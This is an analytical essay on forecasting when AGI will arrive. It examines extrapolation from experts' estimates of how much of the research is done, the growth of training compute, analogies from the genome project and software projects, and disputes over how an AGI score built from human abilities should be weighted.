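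Hanson's writing suggests that he accepts something like this. In one blog post he converts three centuries of AI progress into about twenty doublings of the world economy, at fifteen years per doubling. He then imagines that ems (software copies of human brains) arrive when ten doublings remain and that the economy begins to double every month, so the remaining progress toward AGI would take ten months. He is therefore counting growth in inputs rather than calendar years, and his "centuries" apply only if the economy keeps growing at about today's rate. Xu and Shulman noticed this and sent Hanson a draft of their argument, but he didn't respond.

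This answers the complaint that Hanson confused an exponential process with a linear one, but it makes the reductio harder for him to answer. If each 5 or 10% of progress requires another thousandfold increase in computing, his forecast implies the enormous totals.

Recent years offer a rough test. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as GPT-3 about five years earlier. If a thousandfold increase brings 5 to 10% of the progress needed, AI moved only 5 to 10 percentage points closer to human level between GPT-3 and Grok 4. This seems too little, since the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues rose 30 points in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone. Neither that score nor the size of the largest training run is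 an exact measure, but the comparison favors Xu and Shulman's view that later growth in computing brings more progress than earlier growth.

### If ideas are the bottleneck

Someone could accept every number in the reductio and deny that it matters. Perhaps AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and without them nobody would know how to build it even with unlimited computing power. If those ideas take 372 years to find, the economy of the 2390s might be able to supply 10^76 FLOP, but AGI wouldn't need that much.

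Hanson can't easily use this defense, because he has argued that better hardware drives better algorithms. Algorithms have improved at a rate comparable to hardware in several areas of computing, and he suspects this is because researchers have many decent ideas they can't explore until computers are fast enough. *AGI Timelines* (2016) disputes the evidence for this. The one paper Hanson cites in his book doesn't examine whether hardware causes the improvement in algorithms, and some third factor could be driving both.

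Chess illustrates how hard it is to separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware. One comparison started from Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship. A modern algorithm could have won that event with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of more than a thousand, so hardware seems to have contributed more. But if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015, algorithms look far more important, since no practical amount of hardware would let the old ones play that well. Algorithms and computing power depend on each other, and the share of progress due to each changes with the target level of performance.

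The reductio is strongest if computing power has been the main limit on AI. If the main limit has been ideas, a forecast of centuries could still be defensible, but the forecaster would have to explain why so much recent progress has come with larger training runs.

### What the argument means for the shorter forecasts

The reductio is much weaker against the other surveys. For the full 2016 sample, which had a median of 36 years, the same calculation gives about 10^28 FLOP. This is roughly thirty times the compute used to train Grok 4 and far below the estimate for evolution, so the result is not absurd.

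Xu and Shulman object to the shorter forecasts for a different reason, which is that the respondents' recent experience depended on a kind of growth that has to end. The computing used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year during part of the 2010s, mainly because companies were spending more. Nobody can keep that up for thirty years, because it would multiply the computing by 10^30.

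On its own, that would be a reason to expect AGI later than the extrapolated date. But Xu and Shulman expect perceived progress to accelerate further as systems approach human level, which would bring the date forward. Their argument doesn't establish which effect is larger. It rules out some very long forecasts more convincingly than it supports any particular short one.

### The Human Genome Project

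The Human Genome Project is a favorite example of a project that finished quickly after a small fraction of the work was done. It began in 1990 as a 15-year effort to read all 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA, according to the US Department of Energy (DOE), one of its main funders. In autumn 1998, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 1998) reported that only about 6% of the sequence was complete. At the average rate of those first eight years, the rest would have taken about another 125 years.

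It took less than five years. Strivens (2000), in *Life Will Never Be the Same*, reported from a conference that 85% of the genome was in draft form by May 2000. NHGRI (2003) announced the finished sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule. The story has become more dramatic in retelling. A blog post by akkartik (2007), for example, puts the project at only 1% done after nine years.

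The extrapolation fails partly because the researchers spent most of those eight years on work that had to come first, mapping the genome and improving their methods. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data sharing, the American pilot grants for sequencing human DNA on a larger scale came only in 1996. A review from the mid-1990s, *The Human Genome Project*, found that scientists had met or exceeded most of the early goals, some ahead of time. The project was therefore doing well by its milestones even though it had sequenced hardly any of the bases.

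The planners in 1998 counted on faster sequencing instead of extrapolating from the average pace. Laboratories could by then sequence about 90 million bases a year, which would have completed the sequencing in 31 years. NHGRI planned to raise this to at least 500 million, enough to finish in under six. Competition from the private company Celera also helped. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits it with provoking a large increase in the public project's resources.

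One successful case is weak evidence about AGI. People remember the genome project because it sped up so much, and for every project like it there may be several like Kahneman's textbook, where the early chapters were the easy ones. To learn how often a project with only a small fraction done goes on to finish quickly, we would need a set of projects chosen without knowing how they ended.

The genome project also had advantages that AGI research lacks. Its planners knew the total number of bases, could measure progress in bases throughout, and had a method that already worked, so most of the remaining work required only money and machines. Even so, when the project counted as finished depended on how its goal was defined. NHGRI's 1998 goal covered only the DNA that the technology of the time could reliably clone and sequence. It left out highly repetitive regions such as the centromeres,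 which help chromosomes separate when cells divide. Researchers didn't publish a gapless human sequence until 2022.

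## Why is the fraction so hard to measure?

The planners of the genome project could count the bases they had read and divide by a known total. AI researchers once had a similar measure for chess. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, call this an exception, since most AI forecasts had gone badly. They suggest the chess forecast worked because chess had a widely accepted measure of performance. Nobody had such a measure for progress toward human-level machine intelligence.

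Without such a measure, researchers have to judge both how much of the research is done and how much remains. Some of their errors are random and roughly cancel in a large group, but biases push most answers the same way. Overestimating the fraction makes the extrapolated date too early, and underestimating it does the reverse.

### Problems that grow as people work on them

In Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argues that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. His main example is the self-driving car. Engineers can't test on the road how a car reacts to windblown trash until it can stay in its lane, and it can't cover enough miles to encounter fire crews until it can cope with trash. Newman knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars to confuse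 them. By 2023, sixteen years after a promising competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but they still weren't ready for general use.

Cancer research has followed a similar course. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another. From this, researchers learned that cancer is many diseases, and so a bigger problem than the one they had set out to solve.

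Discoveries like these can stop the fraction from rising. Suppose researchers think AGI will take 100 units of work, and they finish 10 units in twenty years. Over the next ten years they finish 5 more, but also learn that the total is really 150. They are still 10% done, but the extrapolated wait has grown from 180 years to 270.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, describes a related problem in Patel's 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014 he took a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. He now thinks of such projects as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If safe driving requires 99.999% reliability, or five nines, a car that handles 90% of situations is only a fifth of the way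 there, even though it looks nearly finished. Karpathy estimates that his team got through two or three nines in five years.

Newman concludes that forecasts extrapolated from current abilities are likely to be too optimistic. If he is right, people tend to overestimate the fraction of the research that is done, so their forecast dates are too early.

People who have repeatedly seen goals turn out to be further away than they looked can learn to allow for this, which is a good reason to ask veterans, as Hanson did. Karpathy makes such an allowance. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in an interview why AI agents would need a decade to work as well as an employee, rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out. Such an allowance can also be too large, and Karpathy's may have been, since two months later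 he was describing coding agents as alien tools.

Requirements can also shrink. Newman himself points out that people once assumed a computer would have to think to play chess, and that GPT-4 passed a college-level biology exam with much shallower reasoning than almost anyone would have expected. Patel suggested that the self-driving comparison is also too pessimistic because self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that work developers can really skip.

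### Steps that lead somewhere else

Even an accurate measure of progress can measure progress toward something other than AGI. In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel observed that optimism about AI rested on what he called the "first step fallacy", a phrase the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later took up. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is a step toward the goal. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. He went further than most critics and argued that AI might be impossible, in which case it would make no sense to say researchers were partway there.

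An advance in AI can be measured without knowing whether it leads toward AGI. In chess, for example, Russell and Norvig correctly forecast the advance, but the programs that achieved it used methods that had little to do with general intelligence.

Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, had an even more direct measure of progress, which was its number of assertions. According to a calculation in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that number doubles every six years and would reach 100 million in 2032. People hoped that with 100 million assertions, Cyc would know as much as a typical human. On that trend, it has about 50 million in 2026 and is halfway to its target. According to the same passage, the project is doomed because adding assertions doesn't give Cyc the algorithms of a general intelligence.

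Researchers often recognize only in hindsight that a line of work was a mistake. After AI programs began learning to play Atari games in 2013, much of the field spent several years training agents on games, which Karpathy now calls "a bit of a misstep". His own project at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, was closer to useful work but came too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers now build such agents on top of language models, which can already interpret much of what is on the page. A respondent to the 2016 survey could easily have counted both the game-playing agents and the early web agents as progress toward AGI.

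Counting work that leads nowhere makes the fraction too high, but correcting only the fraction can make the forecast worse. Suppose researchers believe they have covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, but half of that progress, which took ten years, turns out to be a dead end. The true fraction is 5%, and the usual formula raises the forecast from 180 years to 380. But if researchers have now abandoned the dead end, the ten productive years are a better guide to their future pace. They covered 5% in those ten years, so the remaining 95% would take 190 years, almost the same as the original forecast.

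The AI researcher Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus's early criticisms in a long paper, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He made fun of the idea that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong, and he followed a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" with one called "Nor Can Dreyfus". The jokes don't show that first-step reasoning is sound, but they do point to a difficulty in accusing someone of the first-step fallacy. We can't say a step leads nowhere unless we know something about the route.

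The charge is also harder to make when one kind of system succeeds at many different things. Newman answered in 2023 that the successes were less varied than they looked. A tennis player who wins all four major tournaments is no closer to winning the Tour de France, and language models were succeeding at tasks that a new employee could do in the first five minutes on the job. This description was fair at the time, but it doesn't fit the agents of late 2025, which, according to 80,000 Hours, built entire apps and computer games over 10 or 20 hours of independent work.

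### Abilities that nobody listed

In 2016, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI systems could and couldn't do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, points out that the table doesn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. By 2025 these were among AI's best-known abilities. In July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

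Ege Erdil cites Hanson's survey as an example of forecasting from past capabilities. He thinks this method is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but poor for tasks it can't do at all. Forecasters tend to assume that future systems will be better versions of present ones. In 2013, for example, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Over the next decade, deep learning produced systems that could do many tasks for which nobody had written rules.

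An ability that no system has shown yet may add nothing to a researcher's estimate, even if most of what it requires is already in place. Tasks with many steps show how this can happen. The table gives the chance that an agent completes 100 steps in a row without a mistake, assuming that errors are independent:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
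| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who counted only finished tasks would see almost no progress until the agent was already getting 95% of the steps right. 80,000 Hours similarly attributes the sudden success of coding agents to mistakes at each step becoming rare enough that delegating a long task was quicker than doing it oneself.

If Erdil is right, forecasters who extrapolate from visible abilities will expect AGI too late. Ng's table is thin evidence for such a general claim, since it is a single magazine table about the systems of its day. AI researchers had wanted machines that could answer questions and prove theorems since the 1950s, so they had already imagined these abilities. Their error was mostly in not foreseeing how soon the abilities would arrive.

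Newman thinks missing abilities create the opposite bias. In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* (2024), he argues that people test AI on what is easy to test, such as passing the bar exam, and forget tasks it can't even attempt, such as managing a room full of third-graders. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate, and can't react to either. The fraction looked high because nobody had counted the sports that require reacting to other players.

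A reader of Newman's essay replied that many of his examples show a lack of access rather than intelligence. An AI can't reminisce with an old friend if it has never seen their messages, or manage a class if it has no cameras or authority. This is a good reply to some of the examples, but it doesn't apply to writing a tightly plotted novel, another of Newman's tasks.

People can also list requirements that turn out to be unnecessary. Many commentators thought agents would need continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) or better internal models of the world before they could take off. Agents took off anyway, and 80,000 Hours could find no progress on either requirement. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including continual learning and reliability, and says language models have made no progress on any of them. By that standard, the fraction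 of the research done in the whole language-model era is zero. This is hard to believe, since making fewer mistakes at each step is progress on reliability.

The fraction is therefore too high if a list leaves out requirements, and too low if the list leaves out partly built abilities or includes unnecessary requirements.

### Better results without better ideas

AI performance can improve without any improvement in the understanding that AGI requires. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that this can happen in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He expects people to build the first AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence. One that already exists is gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. He thinks such ideas come slowly because they depend on rare insights that often have to come one after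 another. On this view, the fraction should measure how many of the necessary ideas have been found, which no benchmark does.

He offers an analogy in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the researcher Abram Demski. Someone who saw the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight might predict a team of horses that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but only because engineers invented several technologies other than horses.

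Benson-Tilsen also thinks people draw the wrong conclusions from language models' output. If a person talks fluently about an area of mathematics, we can usually infer that they would recognize the same ideas in an unfamiliar setting. He says this inference fails for language models because their training favors short tasks with clear answers and plenty of examples. In a post quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Beren Millidge adds that companies spend billions of dollars having experts write questions and example answers for the abilities that benchmarks test, so higher scores may partly reflect that work.

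Benson-Tilsen argues that when a model does something we thought required general intelligence, we should conclude both that the model is more general than we expected and that the task required less generality than we thought. People tend to miss the second conclusion, which would make their estimates of the fraction too high.

Demski replies that arguments like this risk becoming a "god of the gaps", in which creativity always means whatever AI can't do yet. He also doubts that researchers need a complete theory of intelligence, since they can fix one weakness at a time and try again when a fix fails. And some gaps that look fundamental may close. For example, language models need far more text than people do, but entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, roughly matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, using about as much text as a human learns from. Benson-Tilsen answers that this is still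 much worse than current models. By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

Mathematical results from 2026 favor Demski. In the 2025 debate, he said that language models usually made a basic logical error when he asked them to prove a new theorem. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. According to 80,000 Hours, it worked through the possible approaches one at a time and succeeded with a technique from a very different branch of mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI agents have since settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Benson-Tilsen could still point out that all the ingredients of the unit distance result were already in the literature,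 and that he had predicted a shortage of interesting new concepts, not of proofs. But expert-written examples alone can't explain how AI systems solved problems that were still open.

Important ideas can also exist years before they improve results. Deep learning was a niche subject when Karpathy started working on it at the University of Toronto, and the rest of the field embraced it only after the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared in 2012. Anyone who had estimated the fraction from results a few years earlier would have given almost no credit to one of the most important ideas in AI. Demski suspects that many more ideas are waiting for someone to implement them. In some areas, he says, a professor's vision might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build, so AI that writes code quickly could lead to a lot of progress on ideas people already have.

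Hidden conceptual progress therefore makes the fraction uncertain in both directions. Benson-Tilsen says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, and he spreads his forecast widely, with a median of about 2075 that he presents as little more than a guess.

### "90% done" in software projects

Ordinary projects eventually finish, so we can compare their progress reports with what happened. Software developers call the usual pattern the "90% syndrome". Kiewel's *Measuring progress in software development* describes it with an old joke: the first 90% of the project takes 90% of the schedule, and the last 10% takes another 90%. Such a project takes 180% of its planned time, so it is only halfway to its finish date when its managers first report that it is 90% done.

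Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, found ample evidence in earlier research that the pattern is widespread. Using a simulation of a NASA software project, he traced it to two causes acting together. People underestimated the size of the project, and they couldn't measure its progress accurately because they couldn't see how much was finished.

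Figures from another paper by Abdel-Hamid help show how the two causes combine. He discusses a project that took 380 days and imagines a tool that estimated it would take 237. If managers relied on that estimate and measured progress by time spent, they would report 90% completion on day 213, when the project was 56% of the way to its finish date. They might then keep reporting about 90% for much of the remaining 167 days.

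The research firm Standish Group (1999) reported that 12.3% of software applications in 1994 took three times as long as planned. By 1998 this had fallen to 2.5%, while the share that ran less than 20% over had risen from 13.9% to 41.1%. These figures show how often people misjudged the total time even when they knew what they were building, though they measure overruns rather than the accuracy of progress reports. Standish attributed part of the improvement to smaller projects, which may not be an option for AGI researchers.

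Teams can make these reports more accurate. Kiewel's team broke its project down into a tree of all the products it had to deliver, which helped it measure progress and predict the finish date better. The consultant Karl Wiegers recommends allowing for rework, since people who ignore it are almost always too optimistic. InformIT's *How to Effectively Track Software Progress* compares measures based on activities with those based on products. But a team can count the products it still has to deliver only if it knows what they are, and nobody has a list of them for AGI.

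The evidence from software suggests that people overestimate the fraction, but it may not apply fully to AI researchers. InformIT attributes late warnings partly to wishful thinking and the desire to avoid difficult situations. Hanson's respondents had no deadline to meet or manager to please, and most of them said 10% or less, not 90%. If they still underestimated the total by as much as the tool in Abdel-Hamid's example, an answer of 5% should have been about 3%, and the forecast would rise from 380 years to about 620. The extrapolations erred in the opposite direction in language processing, where recent progress gives the clearest check on Hanson's survey.

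### How much the errors matter

Asking more people reduces noise, but even noise can bias a forecast. Suppose 10% of the research was done in twenty years, and half of the respondents say 5% while the other half say 15%. Their average answer is correct and implies 180 more years. But extrapolating from each answer separately gives 380 and 113 years, which average 247. Underestimating the fraction adds more years than overestimating it by the same amount removes, so averaging the years makes the forecast too late. Taking the median, as AI Impacts did, limits the effect of extreme answers but doesn't remove a bias that most respondents share.

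Requirements that nobody has discovered, or a dead end that everyone believes in, make an estimate of the fraction too high. Abilities that are about to appear and the unrecognized value of neglected ideas make it too low. A larger survey can't correct these biases, and forecasters have no standard correction to apply because the biases work in opposite directions and nobody knows their sizes.

A rough estimate may still be better than none. Suppose experienced researchers say their field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5% to 10%. At a constant pace, the remaining time is between 180 and 780 years, too wide a range to give a useful date. If the field's ability doubles every ten years, the range narrows to between 30 and 49 years, because halving the fraction adds only about ten years to the wait. The pace then matters more than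 the fraction, because even at a fixed 5%, the wait varies by decades depending on the doubling time.

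## Can a list of required abilities supply the missing total?

Nobody can calculate what fraction of the research is done without knowing the total, which depends on requirements that researchers may not have discovered yet. Some researchers have tried to set a total anyway by listing what an AGI must be able to do, and have then checked how much of the list current systems cover.

### A test built from human abilities

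Hendrycks and colleagues base their AGI score on the most detailed list. The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction are at the bottom. Psychologists derived the hierarchy with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

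Hendrycks and colleagues divide each broad ability's ten points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. The tasks resemble those psychologists use to test people. In one planning task, the system has to plan a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights, and in a memory task it has to answer a question about the plot of a film it watched last weekend.

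The tasks are examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions, because AI companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to a test.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
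| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on only one. Within memory retrieval, neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, so the official figures leave out a year of rapid progress.

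### "Halfway to AGI"

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, and the editor Laura Hiscott concluded from GPT-5's score that AI was about halfway to AGI. They sorted the remaining work by the size of the advance it needs, from smallest to largest: business-as-usual research, "standard breakthroughs" comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts comparable to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

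Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research will be enough for almost everything on the list. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, for example, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Their evidence is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, and they expect improvement mainly because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. They think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift.

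Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The total rose by 30 points in the about 2.4 years between the two known scores, and at that pace it would reach 95% at a similar date, in the second half of 2028.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The other nine abilities add up to 90 points, so no system can score above 95% without more than half the points for memory storage. Measured progress on memory storage was zero, so applying the extrapolation formula to it alone would mean dividing by zero. Khoja's date therefore depends on a judgment that the breakthrough is fairly close. The evidence is that the leading companies are working on the problem and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks several existing ideas come close to solving it. This judgment may be correct, but it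 is the same kind of expert estimate of remaining difficulty that Hanson asked for.

Memory still appeared to be a weakness a year later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, invents compact notations to keep track of unfamiliar puzzles. But it discards them afterwards and can't build on them in later tasks, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

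### How the weights move the total

Suppose a system scores 90% on knowledge, 60% on reasoning and 0% on memory, and that researchers started from zero ten years ago. The total, and the forecast that follows from it at a constant pace, depend on how much each ability counts:

| Weights for knowledge, reasoning and memory | Total | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 72% | 4 |
| One third each | 50% | 10 |
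| 20%, 20%, 60% | 30% | 23 |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten ability scores alongside the total.

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. A system loses the same ten points for being slow as for retaining nothing, even though a slow system can still learn over time and one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability is related to general intelligence in people. An illustrative set gives reasoning 14 points and speed 6. These weights raise GPT-4's published score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%.

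GPT-5's score goes up partly because memory storage is worth only 7 points in this set, even though Reynolds's main example of a serious defect was a lack of memory storage. Human data may be a poor guide to how much this ability should count, because factor analysis studies differences between people, and nearly all healthy adults can form lasting memories. We can therefore learn little from it about how a mind would function without that ability.

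Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the ten ability scores, because excellent mathematics can then make up for missing memory. Fourati instead calculates a range of means, each more sensitive to weak abilities than the last, and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. One of the means is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make it zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the replacement were a hundred times larger, but still tiny, the geometric mean would be about 25%.

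A measure like this can also jump. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would gain three points, but its geometric mean would go from 16% to about 55%. Progress on such a scale could look slow for years and then look nearly complete after one advance.

The next table extends a straight line through the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals under each scoring method. Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%.

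| Scoring method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Date the line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30% | 64% | Early 2028 |
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | 2036 |

Two points are far too few for a serious trend, but the eight-year spread comes almost entirely from the scoring method, because the models and the tests are the same.

### What counts as having an ability

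The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* criticizes the test for allowing one way of compensating for a weakness and forbidding another without a principled reason. The memory section bars external tools, so a model gets no credit for looking things up in saved notes. Yet the test allowed GPT-5 to write out its reasoning before answering, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic.

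In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and justify the ban by saying that stuffing everything into a model's working memory is inefficient and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The critic replies that expense can't be the criterion, because training a neural network is also an expensive workaround. The critic also objects that the test assumes a single, self-contained mind like a person's. An AGI made of several simple parts that are intelligent only together might fail if examiners tested it with some of the parts switched off.

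This dispute matters for forecasting. If good notes count as memory, the hardest item on Khoja and Hiscott's list might require only ordinary engineering, but otherwise it would need a breakthrough, which could take years.

Tests on unfamiliar games give an idea of how much a test's rules can affect the score. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize reports both scores because the first shows how models compare under identical conditions and the second shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

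Aguilera Briones points out another gap in the definition. The definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously and doesn't specify whether a system that performs well only when a person prompts it should qualify.

### From a share of abilities to a share of research

Even if everyone agreed on the scores, they wouldn't measure how much of the research is done. Suppose nine of the ten abilities take 10 researcher-years each and the last one takes 110. When researchers have finished the first nine, AI has 90% of the abilities, but only 45% of the work is done.

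The abilities also overlap. Language models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. When the same problems are described in text, the best models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the remaining weakness is mostly in perception, so better vision could also earn points for reasoning. The number of missing points may therefore overstate the number of separate problems.

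To get from GPT-5's score to a date, a forecaster has to infer a general ability from test answers, then the research needed to fill the gaps, and then how long that research will take. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence for each step doesn't automatically support the whole chain, because the steps may concern different systems, tasks or conditions. For example, sellers of legal research software advertised it as free of hallucinations because it drew its answers from real documents, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

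The first inference is fairly safe for people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, so an examiner can learn a good deal about untested abilities in a few hours. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, which suggests that its untested abilities are much harder to guess than a person's.

A total also has to belong to a single system. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's models hallucinated less than GPT-5, and that the startup Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies. Adding up the best result for each ability would give more than 57%, but no existing system would have earned that score. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) makes the same distinction about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger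 internal model generated the proposed proof and Astra formalized and checked it, so the work doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof itself.

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* is a popular version of the percentage approach. The consultant Alan Thompson moved it to 98% in July 2026. His definition of AGI requires a physical body, but the robots that prompted the update could screw in a light bulb only 36% of the time.

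### Erdil and Besiroglu's count of capabilities

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used much larger units. They had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 discussion of their forecasts with Patel, they preferred to ask how many major capabilities AI had gained and how many it still lacked. Erdil said that Hanson likes to extrapolate from the small share of the economy that AI had automated, which would put full automation centuries away. He and Besiroglu disagreed with that conclusion.

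Besiroglu counted about three capabilities that AI had gained in the previous ten years, or roughly one every three years. The first was playing complex games, followed by sophisticated use of language, and then abstract reasoning together with coding and perhaps mathematics. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, so each capability took about three orders of magnitude of growth in compute. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act autonomously, and understand images and sound as fully as people do.

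If all three are missing, the two ways of counting give very different forecasts:

- By time, three capabilities at three years each take nine years, until 2034.
- By compute, they take another nine orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought only three or four were left before AI consumed a sizable share of world output, which is enough for about one capability.

Erdil expected an AI that could do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. Three capabilities in twenty years would be about one every seven years, less than half the earlier pace. They expected progress to slow because of the slowdown in compute growth, but gave no formula for the size of the effect. Erdil (2025) reached a similar median in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* with a separate argument, based mainly on the AI industry's revenue, and gave full automation of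 remote work a 30% chance within ten years.

Patel doubted that the missing capabilities were as large as the earlier ones. Turning a language model into a chatbot had taken perhaps 1% more compute, as had teaching it to reason, and he asked why teaching it to use a computer should be different. Besiroglu answered that these steps look easy only because of the work that came before them. In 2015, he said, a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and many other inventions. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go and chess, had once looked like the basis for general intelligence, but people who applied the same method to mathematics got poor results.

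Both sides have a point, and their disagreement shows that a capability isn't a stable unit. How much work a capability takes depends on which others already exist, so the average for the last three may be a poor guide to the next one. The count also depends on how finely the list is divided. Besiroglu counts all complex games as one gain but long-term coherence and autonomy as two possible gaps, although an agent that can't stay coherent can hardly be autonomous. Merging those two would move the first method's date from 2034 to 2031.

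Three events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If major capabilities arrive at random with a constant average rate, seeing three in ten years is compatible with a rate of about 0.8 to 7.8 per decade (a 90% confidence interval). The expected time for three more would then be between 4 and 37 years.

### Their examples in late 2026

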